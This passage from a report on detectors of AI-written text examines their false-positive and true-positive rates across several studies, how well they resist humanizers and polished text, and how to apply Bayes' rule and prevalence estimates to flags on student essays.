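Isley and colleagues report in a footnote that they found no evidence of a higher FPR for international applicants or for those who took an English test, but they don't give separate rates. Under their main, high-confidence rule, about 0.8% of applicants before ChatGPT had a flagged essay, which is around 30 people, judging by the standard errors. A gap as large as the one in the 2023 study would be obvious in a sample of that size, but a twofold gap, such as 20 flags in one group and 10 in another of equal size, would be hard to distinguish from chance.

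These data also allow a rough test of whether a few writers account for most of the errors. In 2021, GPTZero's looser rule flagged 1.0% of essays. If errors were independent and every applicant had the same error rate, 4.9% of applicants with five essays would have at least one flag. If 5% of applicants had a 20% error rate and the rest had no errors, 3.4% would. The actual figure was 4.7%. The percentage of applicants flagged was 4.6 times the percentage of essays flagged in 2020, and 4.3 times in 2022. Independent errors at a uniform rate would give a ratio of about 4.8, and errors concentrated in 5% of applicants would give 3.4.

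False positives in this group therefore seem to have been spread over many applicants, perhaps with some clustering. The calculation is rough, because the published rates are rounded and some applicants wrote more than five essays. It also can't rule out a tiny group at very high risk, because if one applicant in 1,000 had every essay flagged, either rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points.

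Isley and colleagues couldn't measure the TPR because they didn't know who had used AI. But GPTZero's high-confidence rule flagged 29.4% of essays in 2025, so unless its FPR had risen to a similar level, its TPR must have been at least 29.4%. If 10% of applicants wrote within 0.05 of this AI text, as in the example for the average-case bound, the detector would flag at least 24.4% of their essays, which is at least 2.4% of all human essays. Before ChatGPT it flagged between 0.1% and 0.3%. Close overlap was therefore much rarer among these applicants than the example assumes.

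Applicants to one programme do not represent a diverse student body, so the rates may not hold for weaker writers or other kinds of assignment. Isley, Park and Liang and their colleagues also do not report separate rates for writers with autism, dyslexia or ADHD. A higher risk for neurodivergent writers is plausible if some of them use unusually formal or repetitive language, but these studies neither confirm it nor rule it out. Testing it would require verified human essays from enough people in each group. Even if a detector flagged none of 59 essays, each by a different dyslexic student, that would show only that the group's average FPR is below 5%.

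### Changes in human writing

Researchers like to calibrate detectors on texts from before ChatGPT because they can be confident that humans wrote them. But people now read a lot of AI text and may pick up its phrasing. If so, a threshold based on older writing could be too low for current students.

Park and colleagues compared the unedited documents from 2018–2022 with 30,637 from 2023–2025. A RoBERTa classifier flagged 92.7% of the earlier documents and 96.4% of the later ones. Fast-DetectGPT's share rose from 24.7% to 25.8%, while MAGE's fell from 21.9% to 10.1%. These mixed results don't show a general drift towards AI-like writing, and they are hard to interpret. Some later authors may have used AI in their drafts, which would make some flags correct. The company's customers may also have changed, since people who only wanted grammar corrections could now use a chatbot.

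The admissions essays show that false-positive rates can change even without ChatGPT. Between 2021 and 2022, the share of essays that Pangram labelled "AI" or "mixed" rose from 1.6% to 2.8%. The share of applicants with at least one such essay rose from 7.2% to 11.9%, more than chance would easily explain. The applicants may have differed, or more of them may have used writing software that predates ChatGPT. An institution that calibrated this rule on the 2021 essays would have flagged nearly twice the share of essays it expected in 2022.

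After 2022, changes in human style are hard to separate from AI use. GPTZero's high-confidence rule flagged 0.3% of admissions essays in 2022 and 9.0% in 2023. Isley and colleagues attribute the increase to AI use, a much more likely explanation than a sudden change in how people write. But if human writing had also changed enough to raise the false-positive rate from 0.3% to 1%, no one could tell from these figures.

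To measure drift, testers need recent texts that they know to be human without relying on a detector. Supervised exams can supply them, and Hao describes how keystroke and revision records can help distinguish composing from copying. But people may write differently in an exam than at home. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) found that writing conditions can change scores even when the source stays the same. Kirichenko had models from four families write Russian texts on 45 tasks, with instructions that varied from a neutral brief to a request to avoid typical features of AI writing. The change lowered the texts' scores on three measures of AI-likeness and raised them on a fourth. The experiment compared only AI texts, so the effect on human writers could be larger or smaller. An instructor who calibrates on exam essays would still need to check that the threshold works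 for essays written at home.

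## What current detectors achieve at strict false-positive rates

In published tests, the best commercial detectors now flag almost no English text that people write without AI, and they catch nearly all text that a model writes from an ordinary prompt. They catch less AI text when a model imitates a particular author or when someone disguises the text. They also flag many human drafts that a model has only polished.

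### Commercial detectors under a policy cap

Jabarian and Imas applied their policy cap, a fixed limit on the false-positive rate (FPR), to four detectors. Three were the 2025 versions of commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero), and the fourth was an open RoBERTa classifier from 2020, which OpenAI had trained on text from GPT-2. Half of their 1,992 human passages came from novels published before 2000. The rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews from before 2020. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a matching passage for every human one. The table gives the lowest and highest miss rates across the four models.

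| Detector | AI text missed at a 0.5% cap | AI text missed at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

Pangram was the only detector to meet the 0.5% cap on false positives and still catch nearly all the AI text. At that cap, OriginalityAI missed 0.8% of the passages written by Gemini and 23% of those written by Claude Opus 4.

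GPTZero misses 100% of AI text at a 0.5% FPR cap because its scores cluster. It scored 14 human passages (0.71%) as high as the AI passages, and no threshold produced an FPR between 0% and 0.71%. A 0.5% cap allows only about ten false positives among the 1,992 human passages, about four too few, so the threshold has to exclude all 14 along with every AI passage. A 1% cap allows all 14, and GPTZero then misses at most 3% of AI text.

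Jabarian and Imas set these thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the results, so the error rates on human text match the caps by construction. On new text from the same sources, a threshold that flagged ten of the 1,992 human passages could have a true FPR as high as 0.85%. Their results at a cut-off of 0.5 avoid this problem because nobody fitted that cut-off to the passages. At that cut-off, Pangram flagged none of the human text and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of each model's text. This supports an FPR below about 0.15% for these kinds of writing, which don't include student essays.

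The paper's error rates at the best cut-off for each genre involve even more tuning. Pangram's cut-offs ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. Finding these cut-offs requires labelled human and AI texts in each genre, so the error rates are the best the scores allow rather than what a customer would get.

The detectors did worse on short texts. On passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram flagged 1.9% of human Amazon reviews and 2.5% of human restaurant reviews, well above the 0.5% cap. GPTZero flagged about 3% of both. Pangram's highest miss rate was 22%, on news passages by Claude Opus 4, but this was probably two passages out of nine, since all the news rates are multiples of one ninth. OriginalityAI returned no score for some of the short passages. Only about 160 human passages were this short, too few to certify even a 1% false-positive rate.

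### Newer models and imitation of an author

The four models in that study are now old. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI tested newer versions of the same three commercial detectors on text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words from pre-2022 blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Each model read five passages by one of the 99 authors and wrote a new piece in the same style. It then wrote a second piece on the same topic from a plain prompt of a few words.

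Epoch AI used each detector's default verdict instead of setting a threshold, and counted only a clean "AI" verdict as a detection.

| Detector | Human text flagged | Plain AI text missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 (10%) | 25 of 99 (25%) |
| GPTZero (May 2026 model) | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 24 of 99 (24%) |
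| OriginalityAI Turbo 3.0.2 | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) | 53 of 297 (18%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

Imitation affected detection most in scientific writing, where Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 passages. Miss rates for fiction were only 1% to 5%. Scientific prose may leave an author less room to sound different from a model, though Epoch AI didn't test that explanation.

OriginalityAI's 19 false positives included 16 of the 165 fiction passages (10%). In Jabarian and Imas's 2025 study, it flagged only two human passages at a cut-off of 0.5, even though the human passages included 1,000 excerpts from novels. The detector version, the authors and the period all differ between the studies, so we can't tell which of them explains the gap. But anyone relying on the 2025 results alone would have badly underestimated OriginalityAI's FPR on the 2026 fiction.

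In the largest and most recent test, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 4.1 and several general-purpose language models on 36,427 documents from 24 public benchmarks. They gave each language model one document at a time and asked what share of its prose AI had produced, counting an answer of at least half as a flag. Of 9,687 human documents in English, Pangram flagged none and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. With no flags in 9,687 independent texts, the upper bound on Pangram's false-positive rate is about 0.03%.

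That bound applies to a carefully cleaned collection, from which Desai and colleagues excluded non-English documents and human documents whose origin they doubted. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram. The benchmarks are public, so the detectors may have seen some of the texts in training. To test the language models on text they couldn't have seen, Desai and colleagues also used news articles published after the models' release. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of the 812 articles that Pangram labelled human. Those flags could be Gemini's false positives or AI-written articles that Pangram missed.

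Only some chatbots can give an instructor a good answer about whether AI wrote an essay. In a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 flagged none of the fully human texts as AI-written, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged 14% of them. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, averaged 55% accuracy on human and AI prose, barely better than guessing.

### New generations of models

A detector's true-positive rate (TPR) can also fall sharply without any change to the detector. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language models rewrite 4,000 abstracts published in a scientific journal before ChatGPT. The models were from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and dated from June 2023 to August 2026. Nakajima and Mizuno then trained detectors on the rewrites and set the thresholds to flag 1% of separate human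 abstracts.

Detectors trained on a model's own text caught nearly all its rewrites, with a median TPR of 99.9%. Detectors trained only on the same company's earlier models caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 models with a predecessor. But they caught only 27% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, the first open model in a new Meta family. These two models also differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors.

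Retraining fixed most of the problem. A single detector trained on rewrites from all 23 models flagged 0.8% of human abstracts and had a median miss rate of 2.8%, but it still missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Similarly, Pangram 3.3.2 flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

A new language model doesn't change a detector's false-positive rate, but it makes a negative result less informative. A detector that a conference checked in spring may miss almost all the text from a model released in summer, and the conference couldn't tell this from its count of false positives.

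### Open detectors on RAID

An institution can inspect an open detector and run it without sending anyone's work to a company. Cui and colleagues compared 17 open detectors with their own, NormDetect, on RAID, a 2024 benchmark with eight genres, eleven text generators and eleven kinds of alteration. They set one threshold for each detector on 3,000 human-written documents, targeting a false-positive rate of 0.1%, then measured the true-positive rate on 600 AI documents, most of them altered.

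Each threshold was then checked on 7,521 other human-written documents. A detector passed if the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate was at most 1% overall and in every genre.

| Detector | AI text caught | Human texts flagged, of 7,521 | Genres that failed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier | 82.8% | 7 | reviews |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 60.3% | 21 | poetry, Reddit posts |
| AdaDetectGPT | 56.3% | 16 | poetry |
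| NormDetect | 55.5% | 8 | none |
| Binoculars with clipping | 53.2% | 8 | none |
| Binoculars | 50.5% | 7 | none |

The scores in every row except DeBERTa's come from text that Cui and colleagues first cleaned of unusual characters. NormDetect adds a small classifier for each genre to the Binoculars score from cleaned text, which improves its performance by five percentage points.

The three detectors with the highest TPRs all failed the check, by different margins. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 21 human texts (0.28%), nearly three times the target rate, and eight of them were poems. When Cui and colleagues loosened NormDetect's threshold until it also flagged 21 human texts, it detected 61.2% of the AI text, so Fast-DetectGPT's apparent lead came from its extra false positives.

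The DeBERTa classifier failed because it flagged two human-written reviews. Most genres had 1,000 human documents, so a detector could flag four and still pass, but reviews had only 521, so two flags raised the upper bound on the false-positive rate to 1.2%. Across all genres, the classifier flagged seven human texts, as many as Binoculars and one fewer than NormDetect, so its failure is weak evidence that it is less safe for human writers. A better reason for caution is that Cui and colleagues trained it on RAID texts from the same generators, with the same alterations, as the test texts. It might catch much less text from a new model.

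The performance of detectors that use token probabilities also depends on which language models compute them. The results above use a pair of Falcon models from 2023. When Cui and colleagues switched to a pair of newer Gemma 4 models and recalibrated the thresholds, the TPR of cleaned Binoculars fell from 50.5% to 1.3%, and that of Fast-DetectGPT from 60.3% to 0.2%. NormDetect's fell to about 14%. The published detection rate for Binoculars therefore applies only to the pair of models used to measure it, and can't be assumed to hold if an institution upgrades them.

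Reported detection rates on RAID are much higher for commercial products and newer trained classifiers, though at a looser FPR. According to *MELD* (2026), GPTZero catches 92.9% of the benchmark's AI-generated text at a 1% FPR, including altered text, and detectors from Grammarly and QuillBot both catch about 98%. The paper's own open classifier, also called MELD, catches 99.2%. Part of RAID is available for training, so developers can train detectors on its generators and alterations, which they can't do for models that don't exist yet.

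### Text disguised to avoid detection

Some people alter AI text to evade detectors, either by hand or with commercial tools called humanizers. In Cui and colleagues' tests, Binoculars caught 75.5% of unaltered AI text at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, but only 46% after paraphrasing and 14.5% after synonym replacement. Character changes invisible to readers cut detection to 2–4%, but cleaning the text restored it to about 60%.

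Commercial detectors differ greatly in their results. When Jabarian and Imas put all their AI passages through one humanizer, Pangram missed no more than 5% in any combination of genre and model, and OriginalityAI no more than 21%, but GPTZero missed at least half in most combinations. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used a different humanizer on rewritten scholarly abstracts, and Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero caught 4% or less. The study did not check whether the humanized abstracts still had the right scientific meaning, so some may have been too garbled to submit. Even so, a vendor's claim that its detector withstands humanizers holds only for the humanizers it has been tested against.

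### Turnitin's 1%

Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reports the percentage of a document that it considers AI-written. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, gave a document FPR below 1% for scores of 20% or more, meaning that Turnitin expects fewer than one in 100 wholly human documents to score that high. She gave a rate of about 4% for single sentences. If that rate applied equally to every human sentence, an unaided essay of 35 sentences would have one or two highlighted on average, so a highlighted sentence is poor evidence by itself.

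Josh Johnston, Turnitin's vice-president of AI, said in Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) that the company withholds scores under 20% and accepts that it will miss some AI text to keep false positives under 1%. He gave no corresponding true-positive rate.

The same article describes an independent test by the researcher Lucky Atamhenwan, who ran 81 essays through Turnitin. It flagged none of the wholly human ones. That is encouraging but can't confirm the 1% claim, because even if all 81 essays had been human-written, the upper bound on the false-positive rate would be 3.6%. On essays that mixed human and AI writing, Turnitin often overstated the AI share when it was between 15% and 40%, and consistently understated it when it was between 70% and 100%. A rule that treats 30% as minor and 60% as serious would need more accurate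 percentages.

Two other tests suggest limits on detectors' true-positive rates. *The Robustness of AI-Classifiers in the Face of AI-Assisted Plagiarism* (Ibrahim, Al Otaibi and Sibai, 2025) found that Turnitin's accuracy fell slightly on paraphrased AI text and much further on humanized text. The trade site Academic Jobs reports a study of 192 human, AI and hybrid texts in which Turnitin's overall accuracy was 61% and OriginalityAI's was 69%. Because these figures combine all three kinds of text, they don't show how often either product flagged a human author.

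### Polished and translated writing

Karr and colleagues designed their study to distinguish light AI assistance from full AI authorship. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–15 and half from 2023–25. Gemini 3 Flash produced three versions of each abstract: one polished from the original, one polished with the full article as context, and one written from the article alone. The table shows how often the two commercial detectors scored the 2013–15 abstracts and their AI versions at 0.5 or more.

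| Version of the 306 abstracts from 2013–15 | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Polished | 64% | 38% |
| Polished with the article as context | 80% | 45% |
| Written from the article | 97% | 84% |

The polishing went further than a grammar check, because the prompt asked the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human-like and change at least something. A person who accepts a few corrected commas would presumably be flagged less often than these figures suggest, since detectors flagged gentler edits less often in Yu and colleagues' peer-review tests.

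Pangram flagged 15% of the original 2023–25 abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 9%. Karr and colleagues do not count these as false positives, because some authors may have used AI. Pangram flagged 2% of the recent chemistry abstracts and 27% of the recent theology abstracts. Karr and colleagues link this gap to the longer words and academic vocabulary of non-scientific fields, but heavier AI use among recent theologians is at least as good an explanation. Neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15, and some of those should have been flagged too if the style of theology were enough to cause flags.

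Even a detector with no false positives on unaided text can flag many people who follow the rules. Suppose a journal permits polishing, and a fifth of its honest authors polish their abstracts the way Gemini did. If Pangram flagged those abstracts at its 64% rate, the journal would flag about 13% of its honest authors. A stricter threshold would hardly help. When Karr and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of polished recent abstracts that Pangram flagged fell only from 85% to 80%.

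The open detectors have the same difficulty. Cui and colleagues altered 1,000 human documents in eleven ways and kept the detectors' thresholds fixed. The upper bound on NormDetect's false-positive rate stayed at or below 1% for the ten kinds of edit that preserved the writer's wording. When a language model paraphrased the documents, the upper bound rose above 1% for every detector they compared.

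Whether these flags count as errors depends on how a benchmark labels assisted text. Suppose a researcher writes a peer review in Turkish and has a model translate it into English. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a benchmark of peer reviews, labels machine-translated and machine-polished human reviews as human, so flagging the translation would be a false positive. Desai and colleagues label any human text that a model has rewritten or polished as AI prose, however light the edit, so the same flag would be a true positive. In one of their sources, the lightest edits changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram uses a third definition, which counts a text as "AI-assisted" only after a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues left it out of their results for model-edited human text.

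*'Your AI Text is not Mine'* found high false-positive rates even for Pangram under some definitions of AI text, although Pangram's developers train it to keep false positives rare.

### Detectors with a "mixed" verdict

AI-edited text is hard to tell from human text, even when a detector has a third verdict between "human" and "AI". *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) describes a classifier that uses 14 features of style to sort texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. It recognised 89% of the AI-generated texts, but it mistook 32% of the AI-edited texts for human writing and only 5.5% for AI-generated writing.

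Detectors built for the purpose can do better. *MixDetect* (2026) presents a system that estimates which words a model has edited. On the three-way task, the system scored 0.92 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights each class equally and has a maximum of 1. The style-based classifier scored 0.75 on its own test texts.

*C-HAT-Bench* (2026) reports that a simple likelihood score had an accuracy of 52.5% at a 1% false-positive rate on lightly rewritten Chinese text, compared with 58.5% on fully generated text. The paper points out that allowing a higher false-positive rate lets a detector act on weaker signals, but can't restore signals that human-AI collaboration has removed.

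The institution also has to decide how to treat "mixed" verdicts. In Epoch AI's test, counting them as detections would have cut the share of imitations that Pangram missed from 10% to 6% without adding false positives, because no human passage received that verdict. But on the admissions essays from before ChatGPT, counting "mixed" verdicts raised the FPR considerably. Detectors can also disagree with each other. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), researchers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. With "mixed" verdicts counted as AI, GPTZero labelled 108 of the first 500 human and ten of the other 500 AI. Nobody knows how reporters wrote these articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right.

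### A correct flag without a breach

A flag is evidence that a human did not write the text unaided, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model did. In Karr and colleagues' data, Pangram flagged 97% of the abstracts that the model wrote from the article and 64% of those it only polished. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is 97/64, or about 1.5. For GPTZero it is about 2.2. So if an author admits to using a model for polishing but denies anything more, the flag is only weak evidence against that account.

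If the course allowed AI for language editing, a correct flag would not show that the student broke the rules. To show that, the instructor would need evidence about how the student wrote the essay, such as the draft the student gave the model.

A student can also take an argument from a model and write it up in their own words, which many courses would treat as more serious than using a model to polish grammar. Desai and colleagues tested this case with stories that people had written from a model's ideas. Pangram classed the prose as human in 96% of cases, which was correct because people had written it.

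Desai and colleagues also asked the language models who had supplied the ideas. On these stories, Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to AI 98% of the time, compared with 62% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 30% for another Gemini model. When a person had supplied the ideas but a model had written or polished the prose, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a person in 99% of cases. The source of the ideas is closer to what many rules are about, but the percentages for the stories appear to rest on only about 50 texts, and an instructor would be applying them to essays.

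## From a flag to a probability about one paper

To work out how likely it is that AI wrote a flagged essay, an instructor needs the base rate (the share of AI-written essays among those tested) as well as the detector's false-positive rate (FPR) and true-positive rate (TPR).

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose an institution tests N papers and AI wrote a fraction b of them. The detector flags N × b × TPR of the AI papers and N × (1 − b) × FPR of the human ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a flagged paper is AI-written:

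posterior odds = b/(1 − b) × TPR/FPR

This is Bayes' rule. The first factor is the prior odds, before anyone sees the result, and the second is the likelihood ratio of a flag. Odds of x to 1 are a probability of x/(1 + x), so odds of 9 to 1 are a probability of 9/10.

The likelihood ratio of a flag is the detector's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. At a 1% FPR, it is at most 100, and only a detector that catches all AI text reaches that limit. If 10% of papers are AI-written, the prior odds for one paper are 1/9 and the odds after a flag are at most 100/9, a probability of about 92%.

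| Base rate | Highest possible posterior after a flag at 1% FPR | Likelihood ratio needed for a 99% posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9,801 |
| 5% | 84% | 1,881 |
| 10% | 92% | 891 |
| 20% | 96% | 396 |
| 50% | 99% | 99 |

If 10% of papers are AI-written, a detector that caught all of them would need a false-positive rate (FPR) of about 0.11% for a flagged paper to have a 99% probability of being AI-written. Real detectors catch less AI text as the threshold rises, but each flag usually becomes stronger evidence. In Yu and colleagues' peer-review tests, Binoculars detected 45% of AI text at a target FPR of 1% and 17% at 0.1%. These results give likelihood ratios of about 45 and 170, which raise a 10% prior probability to 83% and 95%.

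The same rule applies to a paper that passes. If the TPR is 80% and the FPR is 1%, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.99, which lowers a 10% prior to about 2%.

### A flag and an exact score

The ceiling of 100 applies when we know only that the detector flagged the essay. The exact score can be much stronger or weaker evidence than the flag alone. In the earlier example of two bell curves three standard deviations apart, the detector catches 75% of AI text at a 1% FPR, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 75. But the ratio at a particular score s is exp(3s − 4.5), which is about 12 at the threshold of 2.33 and about 1,800 at a score of 4.

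| What the instructor knows | Likelihood ratio | Posterior at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| The detector flagged the essay | 75 | 89% |
| The score was just over 2.33 | 12 | 57% |
| The score was 3 | 90 | 91% |
| The score was 4 | about 1,800 | 99.5% |

The flag's ratio of 75 is the average of the exact ratios over all the human texts that the detector flags, and a few very high scores pull it up. Half of these texts score below 2.58, where the ratio is at most 25, so relying on the flag alone overstates the case against most people who are wrongly flagged.

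We can treat the student's 93 the same way, using the invented table from the start. At a threshold of 90, that detector flagged 10 of 1,000 human essays and 700 of 1,000 AI essays, a ratio of 70. One of those human essays and 350 of the AI essays scored 98 or more. That leaves nine human and 350 AI essays in the student's range, a ratio of 39. At a 10% base rate, the posterior is 81%, compared with 89% for the flag alone.

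An instructor who has the score should use it, but estimating its likelihood ratio takes a lot of human text. The ratio of 39 rests on nine human essays. With five it would have been 70, and with 14, 25. Fitting a smooth curve to the scores requires less text but assumes a shape for the tail. *FIBER* (2026) presents a detector that estimates how Fast-DetectGPT's scores are distributed for human and AI text. The detector adds the logarithm of the resulting likelihood ratio to the log prior odds, along with a term for other detectors' verdicts. The paper describes the posteriors as model-based estimates that may not stay calibrated when the texts change.

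### What "98% AI" would have to include

Most people who see "98% AI-generated" will take it as a posterior probability, meaning the chance that this paper is AI-generated given the detector's result. Schnell points out that calculating a posterior requires prior probabilities, and the detector has no data on how common AI use is in this class.

A detector could still output a true posterior for some other collection of texts. If its developers calibrated it on equal numbers of human and AI texts, an output of 98% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 49. The posterior would then be 84% in a class where AI wrote 10% of the essays and 33% in a class where it wrote 1%. Isley and colleagues explain that GPTZero estimates a probability for each of its three labels. An instructor can't adjust such probabilities to the class without knowing the mix of texts used to calibrate them.

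*IdeaLens* (2026), which presents a detector of AI-supplied ideas, avoids the problem by treating the model's output as a score. Its developers set a threshold using 80,000 human documents and consider a threshold meaningful only together with the FPR it produces.

Schnell also works out that, if both priors are above zero, the posterior can equal 100% only if a human would have had no chance of writing the text. An essay that a model is a million times more likely than a human to write still falls short of certainty, though in practice that ratio would settle most arguments.

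### The prosecutor's fallacy and Washington State's 1,485 flags

The prosecutor's fallacy, named after the same mistake in court, is to read a 1% false-positive rate as a 1% chance that a flagged student is innocent. It confuses Pr(flag | human), the probability that a human-written paper is flagged, with Pr(human | flag), the probability that a flagged paper is human-written.

Schnell describes a detector that flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human ones. If AI wrote 100 of 10,000 essays, the detector flags 95 of them and 495 human essays, so only 16% of its flags are correct. If AI wrote half of the essays, 95% of the flags are correct. The chance that the detector flags a human essay and the chance that a flagged essay is human are then both 5%, because the groups are equal in size and the detector is equally accurate on both. Anyone used to balanced benchmarks may therefore never notice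 that they are confusing the two.

The problem of false positives can also be overstated. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software*, Davis (2026) explained to instructors at Washington State University why the university had dropped the product. The university ran 148,547 assessments through Turnitin in autumn 2024, and Davis wrote that even with a 1% FPR, almost 1,485 of them were probably wrongly flagged as AI-generated.

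That is 1% of all assessments, but a false-positive rate applies only to the human-written ones, so the figure is right only if students wrote nearly everything themselves. The table assumes a true-positive rate of 80% because Turnitin's actual rate is unknown.

| Base rate | False flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,471 | 1,188 | 45% |
| 10% | 1,337 | 11,884 | 90% |
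| 30% | 1,040 | 35,651 | 97% |

The number of false flags hardly changes between the first two rows, but the share of flags that are correct doubles. The number of false flags alone therefore doesn't measure how far to trust one flag. In the second row, Turnitin wrongly flags over 1,300 papers but correctly flags nearly 12,000, so a student's defender can't show that a flag is meaningless by citing only the false ones. The number of false flags still matters to the university, because each one can put an honest student under suspicion.

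Davis also mentions studies with higher false-positive rates. At a 10% base rate, a 4% false-positive rate would produce about 5,300 false flags, and 69% of all flags would be correct.

### A bound from the flag rate

Washington State's memo leaves out the total number of flags, which would have been more informative than the base rate anyone might guess. Call the share of all papers that the detector flags F. False flags make up (1 − b) × FPR of all papers, so their share of the flags is

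(1 − b) × FPR / F ≤ FPR / F

An institution can calculate the maximum share of flags that are false by dividing the detector's false-positive rate by the share of papers it flags. This doesn't require knowing how many papers are AI-written or how many of those the detector catches. If a detector with a 1% false-positive rate flags 2% of papers, up to half of its flags could be false. If it flags 20%, at most 5% are.

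Turnitin's *US Higher Education Students Outsourcing Writing to AI at Twice the Rate* (2026) reports flag rates for about 43 million submissions between October 2025 and April 2026. Turnitin claims an FPR of under 1% for documents with an AI score of 20% or more. Documents that score above 80% are a subset of those, so the FPR at an 80% cut-off can't be higher.

| Submissions | Number | Scoring above 80% AI | Highest possible share of false flags at a 1% FPR |
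|---|---|---|---|
| US higher education | 33 million | 19.4% | 5% |
| Australian higher education | 3.1 million | 10.2% | 10% |
| UK higher education | 2.1 million | 9.8% | 10% |
| Schools in all three countries | 5 million | 5–6% | 17–20% |

The bound assumes a 1% FPR. If the rate in one course is 3%, the bound triples. A flag also counts as correct here whenever AI wrote the text, even if the course allowed AI use.

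The upper bound on the share of flags that are false can change a lot from one term to the next. *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* is a lecturer's account of running Pangram on seven years of short reading responses from one course. Pangram flagged none of the 278 responses from before ChatGPT, which puts a 95% upper bound of 1.1% on its FPR if the responses are independent. In autumn 2025 it flagged 42% of a sample of 50. The next term the lecturer told students about the checks and gave zeros for AI-written responses, and the share flagged fell to 6%. With an FPR of 1.1%, at most 3% of the autumn flags were false, compared with up to 18% of the next term's. The lecturer doesn't know whether students stopped using AI or got better at hiding it. In either case, a flag became weaker evidence of AI use, though nothing had made the detector more likely to flag an honest student.

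### Estimating prevalence

The flag rate also yields an estimate of the base rate. The detector flags b × TPR of all papers correctly and (1 − b) × FPR wrongly. Setting the sum equal to F and solving for b gives

b = (F − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimate and use it to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. With a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 1% and a flag rate of 8.9%, the estimated base rate is 10%. If the TPR were 50%, the same flag rate would give 16%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate is negative if the flag rate is below the assumed FPR. That can happen by chance, or because the assumed FPR is too high for these writers.

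Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used this correction to compare review papers with other computer-science preprints. One of their two methods, Alpha, estimates the share of AI-generated text in a whole collection from the adjectives in it. On papers from 2020–2022, when the share should have been close to zero, Alpha estimated 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for the rest. Without a correction, they would have found an 11-point difference in AI use even though little AI was available then.

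After the correction, Alpha estimated AI use in 2025 at 28.2% for review papers and 18.9% for the others. Pangram, which had no false positives on the earlier papers, estimated 43.3% and 23.3%. Both methods found more AI use in review papers, but their estimates for those papers differ by about 15 percentage points.

### Why a population is easier to judge than a person

A clue that is almost useless as evidence against an individual can still give a good estimate of how much of a large collection is AI-written. Suppose a word appears in 2% of human-written paragraphs and 6% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 4% of a collection's paragraphs, the formula gives a base rate of 50%. With 100,000 independent paragraphs, chance would shift that estimate by about three percentage points either way.

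Finding the word in a paragraph has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises the probability of AI authorship from 50% to 75%. Most AI paragraphs don't contain the word. Someone analyzing the whole collection can subtract the expected number of false positives without knowing which paragraphs they are, but someone accusing an author has to know whether that author's paragraph is a false positive.

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) relies on word frequencies of this kind to estimate that authors used language models for 68% of paragraphs in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. These estimates don't show which paragraphs in a particular paper were AI-written.

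Large collections reduce chance errors but not mistakes in the assumed rates. If people start using the word themselves, so that it appears in 3% of human paragraphs, the true base rate in the example is 33%, and a million more paragraphs won't correct the estimate of 50%. Students may also avoid telltale words. Mak and Walasek found that eight words associated with ChatGPT became much more common in psychology reports between 2023 and 2024, then declined in 2025.

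A change in the average can also have several causes. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,619 reports from one statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University. Students chose from the same four datasets throughout, yet their style moved towards that of language models after 2022. This shift could have come from a tenth of the students handing in AI-written reports, or from most of them adopting a few habits from reading AI text. The reports also became more like published articles by statisticians, which the instructors would have wanted anyway.

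### How often students submit AI text

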